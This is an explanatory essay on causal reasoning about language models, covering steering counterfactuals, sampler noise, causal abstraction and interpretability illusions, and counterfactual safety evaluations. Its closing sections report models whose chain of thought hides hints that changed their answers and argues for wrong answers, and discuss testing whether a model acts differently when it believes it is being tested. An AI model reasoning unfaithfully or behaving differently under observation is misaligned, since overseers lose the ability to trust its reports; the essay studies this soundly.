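All three rows give refusal rates of 50 per cent without steering and 80 per cent with it, so no number of separate runs under the two conditions could distinguish them. At least 60 per cent of the compliant runs would have refused under steering, because a rise of 30 points means that at least 30 per cent of all runs switch to refusal, and only half of all runs were compliant to begin with.

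A sampler could produce opposed noise just by listing the options from most to least likely before using u. Suppose it breaks the 50–50 tie by listing compliance first, so the model complies when u is below 0.5. Steering moves refusal to the top of the list, and the model now refuses when u is below 0.8. Every run that complied without steering would therefore have refused with it.

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call this kind of quantity a persuasion rate. In their example of an obvious counterfactual, someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. On average it makes no difference which side you guess, but if you had guessed tails this time, you would have won. We are confident of this because the coin would have landed the same way whatever you guessed. With the language model, we don't know whether the sampler's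 draw would also have stayed the same.

### Inferring the noise from the text

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, extend the shared-noise assumption to whole texts using a sampling method called the Gumbel-max trick. The model gives each token v a score, or logit, ℓ_v. The sampler adds to each logit an independent random number g_v from the Gumbel distribution, for which P(g ≤ t) = exp(−exp(−t)), and picks the token with the highest total. The chance of picking v is then exp(ℓ_v)/Σ_w exp(ℓ_w), the probability that the model assigns to v. All the randomness is in the g's, so the text is a deterministic function of the logits and the noise.

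For a choice between refusing and complying, only the difference between the two noise terms matters. When the probability of refusal is 50 per cent, the two logits are equal, so the model complies if the noise term for compliance is larger. Steering that raises the probability to 80 per cent puts the refusal logit ahead by 1.39, so the model complies only if the noise term for compliance is larger by more than that. Given that the model complied without steering, there is a 40 per cent chance that the difference was that large, so steering would have made it refuse in the other 60 per cent of cases, which matches the shared-noise answer.

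Normally nobody has saved the noise, so Ravfogel and colleagues infer it from the text. For each token in the original text, they:

1. draw a value for the winning total, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ exp(ℓ_w);
2. draw totals for all the other tokens, from Gumbel distributions shifted by their logits and cut off at the winning total;
3. subtract the logits, which leaves the noise.

They then run the altered model with this noise, drawing fresh noise if the new text is longer than the original. The original text doesn't determine the noise exactly, so repeating the procedure gives a range of possible counterfactual texts.

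### Side effects of editing and steering

Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to check whether interventions change things they are not meant to change. They had GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b continue the first five words of randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences, with 500 continuations for each intervention. They then generated the counterfactual text for the altered model and measured how many edits would turn the original text into the counterfactual.

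The most precise method was MEMIT, which changes a stored fact by adjusting a few of the model's weights. Its two edits moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome and koalas from Australia to New Zealand. 10 to 15 per cent of the text still changed, even though most of the passages had nothing to do with either edit. Steering and instruction tuning changed more. In one case, the text described an Egyptian weightlifter as a squash player after instruction tuning.

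If an intervention left all the probabilities unchanged, the same noise would produce the same text. Any difference in the text therefore shows that the intervention changed the probabilities, which is a level 2 fact. The size of the difference is harder to interpret, because it depends on the sampler and because one changed word can alter the rest of the sentence.

Another test of the Louvre edit used 75 sentences that originally placed the museum in Paris. The edited model placed it in Rome in 54.6 per cent of the counterfactuals and still placed it in Paris in 45.4 per cent. The edit also changed other details. In one sentence, the museum's founding in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre became a founding in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. The figure for Paris may slightly overstate how often the edit fails, since noise inferred from a sentence about Paris tends to favour Paris in the rerun.

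### Should the noise carry over?

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other samplers with the same probabilities would give different counterfactuals. They defend their choice partly by appealing to counterfactual stability, which means that an intervention can replace the original outcome with another only if it multiplies the new outcome's probability by a larger factor than the original's. Steering multiplies the probability of refusal by 1.6 and that of compliance by 0.4, so stability rules out any run in which steering turns a refusal into compliance. With two options, this is the monotonicity assumption from medical trials, and it yields the 60 per cent answer. They also prove that, with more than two options, a sampler that adds independent noise from one distribution to each logit and picks the highest total must use Gumbel noise.

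Beckers objects that a language model's sampler is meant to be random, and that we should model it that way. On this view, a different prompt would have changed the conditions under which every token was drawn, so we can't use the actual run to infer what the model would have produced. We can instead run the model again on the new prompt. Beckers proves this for changes to the prompt. If we treat steering as another input, the same reasoning gives 80 per cent in our example. Counterfactual and interventional probabilities then have the same values, although they are still answers to different questions.

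The two views differ most clearly when an intervention doesn't change the output probabilities. Suppose a model is equally likely to pick any number from 1 to 1,000 under either of two prompts. If it picked 1 under the first prompt, counterfactual stability implies that it would certainly have picked 1 under the second, whereas Beckers puts the chance at 1 in 1,000. I don't think either answer is obviously wrong.

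Stability also doesn't single out the Gumbel method. In another of Beckers's examples, the new prompt rules out the option that originally came up and gives two others probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The Gumbel method changes these probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65, which stability doesn't require.

The better choice may depend on the purpose. Shared noise is useful for keeping two texts close together. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) infers noise from a student's writing and reuses it to generate a version that deserves a different mark but still resembles the original. On one dataset of school summaries, agreement between intended and estimated marks was 0.67 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.33 for the best alternative. But the student did not write by sampling from a language model, so the generated version is a helpful example but doesn't show what the student would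 have written. As Beckers points out, closeness is unhelpful for explaining an output by finding a small change to the prompt that would have changed the output a lot.

### When a recorded seed settles the matter

Computers usually produce "random" numbers by a deterministic calculation from a starting value called a seed. If a developer has recorded the seed, the noise doesn't have to be inferred. The developer can rerun the prompt with the same seed and steering added, and see whether the model refuses or complies. As Beckers notes, the probability of the counterfactual is then always 0 or 1. Repeating this for many runs in which the model originally complied would show what share of them switch to refusal for that sampler.

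The seed is enough only if the developer also has the same weights, prompt, settings and sampling software. The developer can check this by first rerunning the model without steering, which should reproduce the original text word for word. If it doesn't, something that affected the output is missing from the record. People who use a commercial model through a company's website usually have no access to the seed, so they can't do any of this.

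Beckers also questions whether the answer would be useful. Suppose a sampler uses the time of day as its seed. Then what the model would have written in response to a different prompt could change if the user had also sent it a second later. The replay is exact, but its result depends on that particular software, and another sampler with identical probabilities might have given the opposite result. An investigator may still want to know what would have happened in this run on this machine, but a developer deciding whether to turn steering on for future users needs only the refusal rates of 50 and 80 per cent.

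### Which counterfactuals can an experiment sample?

Experimenters can also get level 3 evidence without rerunning. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, call a distribution realizable if some sequence of physical actions lets an experimenter draw samples from it. Realizability differs from identifiability because the experimenter samples the distribution directly instead of calculating it. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) notes that a counterfactual can have a definite meaning even when no available experiment can measure it.

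An ordinary randomised trial overrides a person's own choice of treatment, but sometimes an experimenter can record that choice before assigning treatment at random. In the earlier example of patients choosing between a human doctor and an AI system, researchers could ask each patient which they wanted and then flip a coin. The survival rate among patients who wanted the doctor but got the AI would directly show how such patients fare with the AI. This method would still work with three or more options, but the subtraction used in that example would not.

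Raghavan and Bareinboim generalise this to what they call counterfactual randomisation, which changes the value that some of a variable's effects receive and leaves the original value for the others. In their example, auditors worry that an AI system for issuing speeding tickets is biased against red cars. Colour might also affect how fast a car goes, because other drivers react to it. So the auditors film a blue car and recolour it red in the footage, which leaves its motion unchanged. This gives samples for a level 3 quantity, the chance of a ticket if the car had looked red to the system but moved as it does when blue. Path patching does much the same inside a network.

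Their paper includes an algorithm that determines, for any counterfactual distribution, whether such experiments can sample it. The main obstacle is the assumption that a unit, such as a patient, can go through each causal mechanism at most once. Even if an antidote reversed a drug's effects, the patient might have developed tolerance, so a second trial would be like testing a new patient.

This constraint doesn't apply to a saved network with saved noise, because a researcher can restore the same state as often as they like. If the noise wasn't saved, a second run has the same prompt and weights, but the background factors may have changed, as they did for the patient who developed tolerance.

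### Are untestable questions worth asking?

Some statisticians think we should avoid questions no experiment can answer. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid grants that people can often solve a problem with or without counterfactuals and get essentially the same answer. In other cases, he complains, "you're just getting out some arbitrary assumptions you put in". The steering example fits this description well, because the answer is 60 per cent if we assume shared noise and 80 per cent if we assume independent noise.

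Wang, Richardson and Robins take a milder position. They use potential outcomes (the outcomes a person would have under each treatment) but focus on interventional questions, because counterfactual ones typically require stronger and often untestable assumptions. They also describe single-world intervention graphs, which represent potential outcomes without all the assumptions of a structural causal model.

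According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Dawid's objection holds for the joint distribution of a person's two potential outcomes, which is metaphysical, but not for the distribution of each outcome separately. In our example, experiments can test the refusal rates of 50 and 80 per cent, but not the shares in the table.

*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) treats the choice between such tables as arbitrary and unfalsifiable, and proposes a way to make that choice explicit and keep it separate from what experiments can test. It argues that such choices are still worth making because ideas like fairness to individuals depend on counterfactuals. Shpitser and Pearl suggest using bounds to see how much an answer depends on untested assumptions.

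*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) raises a deeper objection, that potential outcomes make sense only if the present state of the universe completely determines its future. Whether or not this holds for patients, it is a reasonable assumption for a network running from a recorded seed, but not when other people are involved. If a model had refused in the middle of a long conversation, the user would have written something else, and nobody can restore the user to an earlier state to find out what.

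The same work argues that decisions need only probabilistic predictions based on what we know at the time. That seems right for deciding whether to use steering, but not for deciding who is to blame afterwards. Pearl notes that a civil court asks whether the injury would, more likely than not, have been avoided without the defendant's action. Suppose a company left steering off and the model gave someone harmful instructions. If the model refuses such requests 50 per cent of the time without steering and 80 per cent with it, the chance that steering would have prevented the harmful response is at least 60 per cent, which meets the court's standard under any assumption about the noise. If steering raised refusals only to 60 per cent, the chance would be 20 per cent with shared noise, 60 per cent with independent noise and 100 per cent with opposed noise. The verdict would then depend on how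 the sampler worked, and a recorded seed would be valuable evidence.

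## Can causal abstraction show what a model computes?

A network's weights determine what happens when someone changes an activation, but not which activations correspond to a human concept. Causal abstraction is a way to test claims about that correspondence. A simple causal model is a causal abstraction of a network if the two give matching results under matching interventions.

A network that adds three digits, x, y and z, might add x and y first and then add z. As a causal model, this hypothesis has two equations, S = x + y and O = S + z, where S is the partial sum and O is the output. The network's neurons aren't labeled, so the hypothesis must also specify a group of neurons, G, that holds the partial sum.

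### Swapping the partial sum

Researchers test such a hypothesis with interchange interventions, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as swapping representations created for one input into the model while it processes another. For the adding network, the steps are:

1. Run the network on a source input, say 6, 1 and 5, and save the activations of G. If the hypothesis is right, they hold 6 + 1 = 7.
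2. Run the network on a base input, say 2, 3 and 4, but overwrite the activations of G with the saved ones.
3. Make the same change in the simple model by setting S to 7 and leaving z at 4, which gives 11.
4. Check whether the network also outputs 11.

This is activation patching, except that the hypothesis implies a particular new output. If G holds something else, the network outputs a number other than the predicted one.

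| What G holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The partial sum x + y | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| Only x | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| Only y | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |
| The final answer | 12 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 9 |

The general definition uses a map, τ, that translates any state of the network into a state of the simple model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, set it out formally, building on work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. Every state of the simple model must be the translation of some state of the network, and interventions must match. Roughly, if τ translates the activation pattern c as S = s, then for every input x,

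τ(network run on x with do(G = c)) = simple model run on x with do(S = s)

In practice, researchers only use patterns that some input or earlier swap produces.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), the main account of the theory by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, breaks such translations into three operations. For the adding network, marginalisation means ignoring the neurons that play no part in the hypothesis. Variable merge means treating all the neurons in G as one variable, and value merge means treating different patterns for the same sum, such as those for 6 + 1 and 3 + 4, as one value.

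### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks rarely match a simple model perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the simple model's. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes IIA as a graded measure of faithfulness. In this invented example, the outputs match after three of the four swaps, so the IIA is 75 per cent.

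| Base input | Source input | Simple model's output | Network's output | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 6, 1, 5 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 11 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | 4, 5, 0 | 9 + 1 = 10 | 10 | Yes |
| 7, 2, 3 | 3, 0, 9 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 | Yes |
| 9, 8, 2 | 1, 0, 8 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 5 | No |

An IIA is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the base input is 2, 3, 4 and the source input is 1, 4, 8, both partial sums are 5, so the correct output after the swap is still 9. Even neurons that do nothing would pass this test. With random digits, the partial sums match in about 7 per cent of pairs, but in a task with two possible answers, an IIA of 50 per cent may be no better than guessing.

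### Learning where to swap

The partial sum might be spread over many neurons that also hold other information, in which case no group of whole neurons would pass the test. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed, therefore looks for directions in the space of activations instead. It rotates the activations with a matrix R, swaps the first few coordinates of the result, and rotates back:

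h_new = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h_base + D R h_source]

The matrix D selects the coordinates to swap, and I is the identity matrix. Training adjusts R so that the network's output after each swap matches the simple model's, while the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers then measure IIA on new pairs of inputs.

DAS can find variables that no single neuron holds, but it also changes what a high IIA means. When researchers choose G in advance, the swaps test their choice. With DAS, an optimiser has searched a great many possible swap locations for one that gives the desired outputs.

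### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, researchers change a variable and check whether the output changes as predicted. In causal scrubbing, they make changes that should have no effect if the hypothesis is right. Asiaee describes causal scrubbing as testing hypotheses through resampling that preserves behaviour.

Suppose the adding network is processing 2, 3 and 4. If G holds only the partial sum, its activations can be replaced with those from any input with the same partial sum, such as 4, 1 and 7. The activations that supposedly hold z can come from any input where z is 4, such as 0, 8 and 4. Everything the hypothesis leaves out can come from a random input. The network should still output 9. Researchers repeat this with many inputs and random replacements, and measure how much of the network's performance remains.

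Causal scrubbing can reveal omissions that interchange interventions might miss. If a neuron outside the hypothesis matters, giving it a random value will tend to produce errors. But a vague hypothesis passes easily. If someone proposes only that every neuron depends on all three digits, each activation can only come from a run on the same input, so the output can't change.

### Are the two tests at different levels?

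Joshi and colleagues put DAS at level 2, reasoning that interchange interventions test for a regularity across pairs of inputs and skip the steps of abduction, action and prediction that define a counterfactual. They put causal scrubbing at level 3 as a test of whether a mechanism fully explains a behaviour, but elsewhere they cite the paper that introduced the method as an example of level 2 evidence.

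The two methods are at the same level. Both set activations to values from other runs and report an average over many inputs. Causal scrubbing also skips abduction, and because it picks replacements at random, it is if anything less tied to a particular case. It is a more demanding test, though, because its hypothesis covers the whole computation and implies that everything else is irrelevant.

In a deterministic network, we can also use a single swap to answer a level 3 (counterfactual) question about that run, as we can with patching. Averaging the results of either method gives a level 2 (interventional) quantity.

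Causal abstraction can be defined at more than one level. In *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, Schooltink and Zennaro (2026) compare two ways to get from a detailed model to an answer in a simpler one: simplifying the model and then computing the answer, or computing the answer and then simplifying it. They define the abstraction's error as the largest disagreement between the two results, with separate versions for observations and interventions. For the coin models X = U, Y = U and X = U, Y = X, the error would be zero at level 1, because the models agree on every observation, but not at level 2.

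### Three neurons and three explanations

A perfect score on both tests doesn't always show what a network computes. For example, a tiny network could have three neurons, n₁, n₂ and n₃, which copy x, y and z. Its output would be n₁ + n₂ + n₃.

To test whether the network adds x and y first, let G be n₁ and n₂. If we swap in their values from a run on 6, 1 and 5 while the network processes 2, 3 and 4, it outputs 6 + 1 + 4 = 11, as predicted. The prediction also holds for every other pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100 per cent. Causal scrubbing gives a perfect score too, because replacing 2 and 3 with 4 and 1 leaves the output at 9.

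But if G is n₂ and n₃, the hypothesis that the network adds y and z first also gets 100 per cent on both tests, and so does the hypothesis that it adds x and z first. All these hypotheses are wrong about the order, because the network adds x, y and z in one step.

The definition of abstraction permits all three explanations because it allows a pair of neurons to count as one variable whose value is their sum. The experiments were sound, since no confounder interfered, every activation was one that the network produces naturally, and the results hold for every possible input. Any of the three explanations can be used to predict what these swaps will do, but finding out whether there is an intermediate step requires other evidence, such as whether x and y can still be read separately from the layer. A probe would show that they can, so here evidence from level 1 helps to interpret a result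 from level 2.

Moving up to level 3 would not help choose among the three explanations. They group and describe the neurons differently but imply the same behavior, so all three would still fit the answer to every counterfactual question about the neurons.

The same problem affects trained networks. Sutter and colleagues cite Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025), who showed that many different algorithms can align with one neural network.

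### Can any network match any algorithm?

Sutter and colleagues proved a more drastic result. DAS normally uses a rotation, which is a linear map, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. They showed that if the map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
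- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the variables of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, transformers (the usual architecture for language models) with random weights satisfy the second condition with probability 1.

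The result makes sense if you think of the map as a lookup table. Every input leaves a distinct pattern of activations, so the map can in effect look up which input the network received and relabel the pattern with the variables of whatever algorithm the researcher has in mind. After a swap, it can look up a pattern that makes the network give the desired output, so the map is doing the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

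A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so the team also trained maps of varying complexity. In one task, a network received two pairs of vectors and had to output "true" if the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither, and "false" otherwise. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and solved the task with over 99 per cent accuracy. With linear maps, the IIA for an algorithm that checks each pair separately fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer represents the results of those checks there. With non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map achieved an IIA of over 80 per cent on an untrained network with random weights.

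They also used the task from the earlier patching experiments, in which a model must identify who receives an object. The algorithm finds the repeated name and outputs the other one. They tried to align it with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. With non-linear maps, the alignment was nearly perfect for models with random weights at every size, and the algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA from the start of training.

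One exception was an algorithm that stores the first vector in the task with four vectors. Its accuracy stayed at around 50 per cent, even with a non-linear map. When the team cut the training data for the map from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, accuracy on those examples rose to over 99 per cent. So the map could memorise a small set but lacked the capacity to fit the large one. In practice, the size of the map and the amount of data place some limit on which algorithms researchers can align.

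### Restricting the map and testing on new inputs

An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance as it learned the task, as we would want from a measure of what the model computes. The restriction also has some empirical support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do.

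This makes a linear map a reasonable default, but using one assumes that networks store information linearly, and the swaps don't test that assumption. If a model stores something non-linearly, a search restricted to linear maps could miss it. Linear maps can also compute part of the answer themselves, since their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, and recommend deciding case by case.

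Testing on new inputs is a more direct check. In the main experiments with names, the test sentences were new, but the names in them had appeared in training. When the researchers used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer find a working alignment for the random model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still gave perfect results and the linear map did reasonably well.

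This suggests that the map for the random model had learned facts about particular names, while the map for the trained model relied on something more general. It also shows that ordinary held-out data may not be enough to detect memorisation. The new inputs have to differ from the old ones in whatever the map could have memorised.

Neither reply solves the problem of the three neurons. Each of those explanations uses the simplest possible map and works on every input.

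### How a swap can create the effect it is meant to find

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an illusion that can arise with linear maps. Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b. Activation a is 1 for dangerous prompts and −1 for harmless ones, but later layers ignore it. Activation b is 0 for every prompt, but the model would refuse if b were positive. So neither activation explains why the model refuses dangerous prompts.

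DAS might still choose the direction a + b. Swapping along this direction replaces the sum with its value from the source run and leaves the difference, a − b, unchanged. A harmless prompt gives a = −1 and b = 0, so the difference is −1. A dangerous prompt gives a sum of 1. Swapping that sum into the harmless run gives a = 0 and b = 1, and the model refuses. The swap combines a, which carries the information but has no effect, with b, which has an effect but normally never changes. The result therefore makes it look as if DAS has found where the model represents danger when it hasn't.

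In this example, a second experiment exposes the illusion by copying both activations from the dangerous run, which gives a = 1 and b = 0, and the model still answers. But if the layer also contained the real representation of danger, copying the whole layer would make the model refuse, and this check would not reveal that DAS had picked the wrong direction.

The swap worked by giving b a value it never has in ordinary use. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three popular intervention methods all shifted activations away from their natural distribution: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS.

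Some of this is unavoidable. If the natural values of two activations fill a circle, combining the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another will sometimes give a point outside the circle. Grant and colleagues proved that this happens with nearly every shape. The exception is a box aligned with the axes, where each activation can take any of its values regardless of the others.

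Even the three-neuron network can run into this if DAS swaps only the sum n₁ + n₂. Suppose the network is processing 1, 8 and 2, and the sum comes from a run on 0, 1 and 5. The sum becomes 1 while the difference, n₁ − n₂, stays at −7, so n₁ is −3 and n₂ is 4. The output is 3, as predicted, although n₁ normally holds a digit from 0 to 9. Its negative value is harmless here because later computation depends only on the sum, but it would matter if another part of the network responded to negative numbers.

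Grant and colleagues call the second kind of case "pernicious". As a partial remedy, they add a penalty to the DAS training objective that keeps the altered activations close to natural ones with the same values of the simple model's variables. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the altered activations more natural without reducing IIA. In small synthetic tasks, alignments that strayed less from the natural distribution also worked better on new classes of input. Grant and colleagues caution that staying close makes hidden pathways less likely to matter but doesn't rule them out.

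### Does this happen in real language models?

It is hard to tell when an intervention has worked through the wrong mechanism, because nobody knows the right mechanism in a real model. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so they didn't change the models' answers to those prompts. But an intervention could activate them, and the researchers could then switch them off to see whether the intervention still worked.

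One task was choosing "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen trained DAS on models in which they had planted pathways. When these pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes on this task got more than half of their effect from the pathways. The share was between 6 and 25 per cent when the researchers designed the pathways to keep every neuron within its range, so that only the combination of values was unusual.

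The results varied more when the task was to choose between "is" and "are". In GPT-2 small, whose own signal for this choice is strong, at most 7 per cent of successes with the more visible pathways depended mainly on them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 47 to 76 per cent. DAS seems to use whichever route is easier, so a high IIA could come from the model's normal computation or from a shortcut that only the experiment activates.

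On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how far altered activations are from natural ones did worse than guessing at detecting the shortcuts, because successes that used the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that small, ordinary-looking changes can alter the decision through the planted pathways, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change.

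Their method for checking later layers worked better. It limits each later neuron to the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. For the more visible pathways, a success that used the wrong mechanism scored higher than a genuine one 82 to 100 per cent of the time. When every neuron stayed within its range, that rate fell to between 39 and 70 per cent in the three larger models. A variant that also checks for unusual combinations of neuron values did better in most of those tests, but was no better than chance on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

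DAS can also be trained to avoid shortcuts. In GPT-2 small, nearly 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on the more visible pathways. A penalty for unusual activity in later layers cut that share to under 5 per cent. DAS still succeeded 87 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 94 to 98 per cent without the penalty. But when the researchers barred DAS from the directions that held the model's real signal, over 90 per cent of its remaining successes on the task came from the planted pathways, even with the penalty.

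These results show what DAS does when a shortcut exists, but they don't establish whether trained models contain such shortcuts. Researchers had already disagreed about how common Makelov's illusion is in practice. When Liu and Chen ran the same check on models without planted pathways, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions of the standard kinds relied on neurons outside their normal range.

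That is reassuring only about the kind of shortcut the check can detect. In the models with planted pathways, it caught 80 to 94 per cent of the wrong-mechanism successes that involved out-of-range neurons and at most 2.6 per cent of those that did not. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from a few of the main directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of its successes on the "is" or "are" task depended on later neurons outside their normal range. They call these candidate wrong-mechanism successes, since nobody knows the right mechanism in an unmodified model.

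As with steering, a shortcut matters less to a developer who only wants to control the model's answers than to a researcher who wants to know how the model normally chooses them.

### Benchmarks with known answers

MIB, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, is one of the best-known benchmarks for comparing mechanistic interpretability methods on the same tasks. A benchmark that ranked methods only by IIA would have the weaknesses described above, because a flexible map or a hidden pathway can raise the score. Researchers can avoid this by planting pathways, so that every intervention has a known label. Other researchers build networks from a program, or train them to contain a known circuit, so that there is a right answer to recover.

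Success on such a benchmark is good evidence that a method can find a mechanism someone built into a model, but weaker evidence that it can find mechanisms a model learned on its own, which may be less tidy. The designers also have to decide which answers are correct when several explanations fit. For the network with three neurons, they could accept any order of addition, or only the explanation with no partial sum, and a method that did well under one rule could fail under the other.

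## What does counterfactual evaluation of a model's behaviour test?

Many safety tests measure only a model's behaviour and don't alter its internals. Researchers call several of these tests counterfactual, but most of those compare averages over repeated runs, so they are level 2 (interventional) experiments.

| Practice | What it estimates | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the model with one feature of the prompt changed | How often a behaviour occurs under do(prompt = edited version) | 2 |
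| Resample from a chosen point in the model's written reasoning | How often each answer follows under do(reasoning so far = chosen text) | 2 |
| Estimate from an old policy's logs how a new one would have done | The average outcome under do(policy = new) | 2 |
| Change whether the model takes a situation for a test | How often a behaviour occurs under do(belief = not a test) | 2 |
| Ask whether the model would have acted differently in one particular run, had it not taken it for a test | The chance of different behaviour, given what it believed and did | 3 |

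### Changing one thing in the prompt

Paired tests are older than language models. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, describes a study by Moss-Racusin and colleagues in which academics assessed identical applications for a lab manager job under the name John or Jennifer. They were significantly more likely to favour John. Shukla calls this counterfactual reasoning because everything except the name stays constant, but the study estimates the name's effect on the average judgement, which is a level 2 quantity.

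*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of test for language models. In one case, the task was to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B incorrectly stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the parameters to a and b, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names were a cause.

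An effect this large also nearly answers the level 3 question. If we treat the two rates as exact, at least 25 of every 26 mistaken responses (96 per cent) would not have contained the mistake under the new names, whatever we assume about the sampler's noise. We can infer much less about individual responses from smaller effects, as in the earlier steering example.

Karvonen and colleagues' system, CHIVE, finds behaviours as well as their causes. It samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and an investigator model flags anything unexpected and tries 5 to 15 edits to find out what drives it. The researchers count an edit as changing a behaviour if its rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moves by at most 15. They treat these outcomes as ground truth, but not the investigator's explanations. An edit may change several things at once,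 and some outputs shift with any rewording, as when a story's protagonist changes from Sarah to Anna. They therefore use further AI judges to filter out confounded and unstable cases.

Karvonen and colleagues then gave another AI system a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The system predicted no better when given any of three tools that read the model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. The tools' outputs almost always described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The output of one tool, which describes activations in ordinary language, explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that worked. Level 1 evidence typically has this limit. The researchers had ruled out patching and steering because those would come close to running the experiment.

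They also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The models improved on new cases, but a different model trained on the same data did just as well. So even a model's correct predictions about itself may come from general knowledge of how it behaves.

### Estimating a new policy's results from old logs

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Off-policy evaluation uses records from an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do, which is useful when trying out the new policy would be slow or risky.

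Suppose a chat system refuses a certain kind of borderline request 80 per cent of the time and answers it 20 per cent of the time, choosing at random. Among 1,000 such requests, users are satisfied with 80 of the 800 refusals and 120 of the 200 answers, so overall satisfaction is 20 per cent. The developer is considering a policy that would refuse 30 per cent and answer 70 per cent. The standard estimate reweights each record by how much more or less often the new policy would take the recorded action:

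Estimated value = (1/n) Σ r_i × π_new(a_i|x_i) / π_old(a_i|x_i)

Here x_i is a request, a_i is the action, r_i is the outcome (1 for a satisfied user), and π is the probability that a policy assigns to the action. Refusals get a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and answers get 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The estimate is (80 × 0.375 + 120 × 3.5)/1,000, or 45 per cent.

This works because the old system's random choices amount to a randomised trial. If moderators had picked which requests to answer, using information missing from the logs, the estimate could be as misleading as the raw hospital records. The old policy must also have tried everything the new one would do. If it had answered only 1 per cent of requests, the estimate would depend mainly on about ten answers, each with a weight of 70. Long conversations make this worse because the weights for each action are multiplied together. If the new policy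 is twice as likely as the old one to take each of the 20 recorded actions in a conversation, that conversation gets a weight of over a million.

Although the question is how a policy *would have* done, the answer is an average, so it is at level 2.

### Does the written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. People who oversee a model can read this text for signs of trouble, but it may not reflect what drove the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses a causal graph to describe this problem. The reasoning is faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the written text, and unfaithful when the prompt also affects the answer by a path that bypasses the text.

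Researchers usually test this by asking a model a question with and without a planted hint, picking out the cases where the hint changed the answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version from 2023, in which Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one always came in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and biases of this kind cut accuracy by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

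In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six types of hint to test how often two reasoning models disclosed the hints that influenced them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

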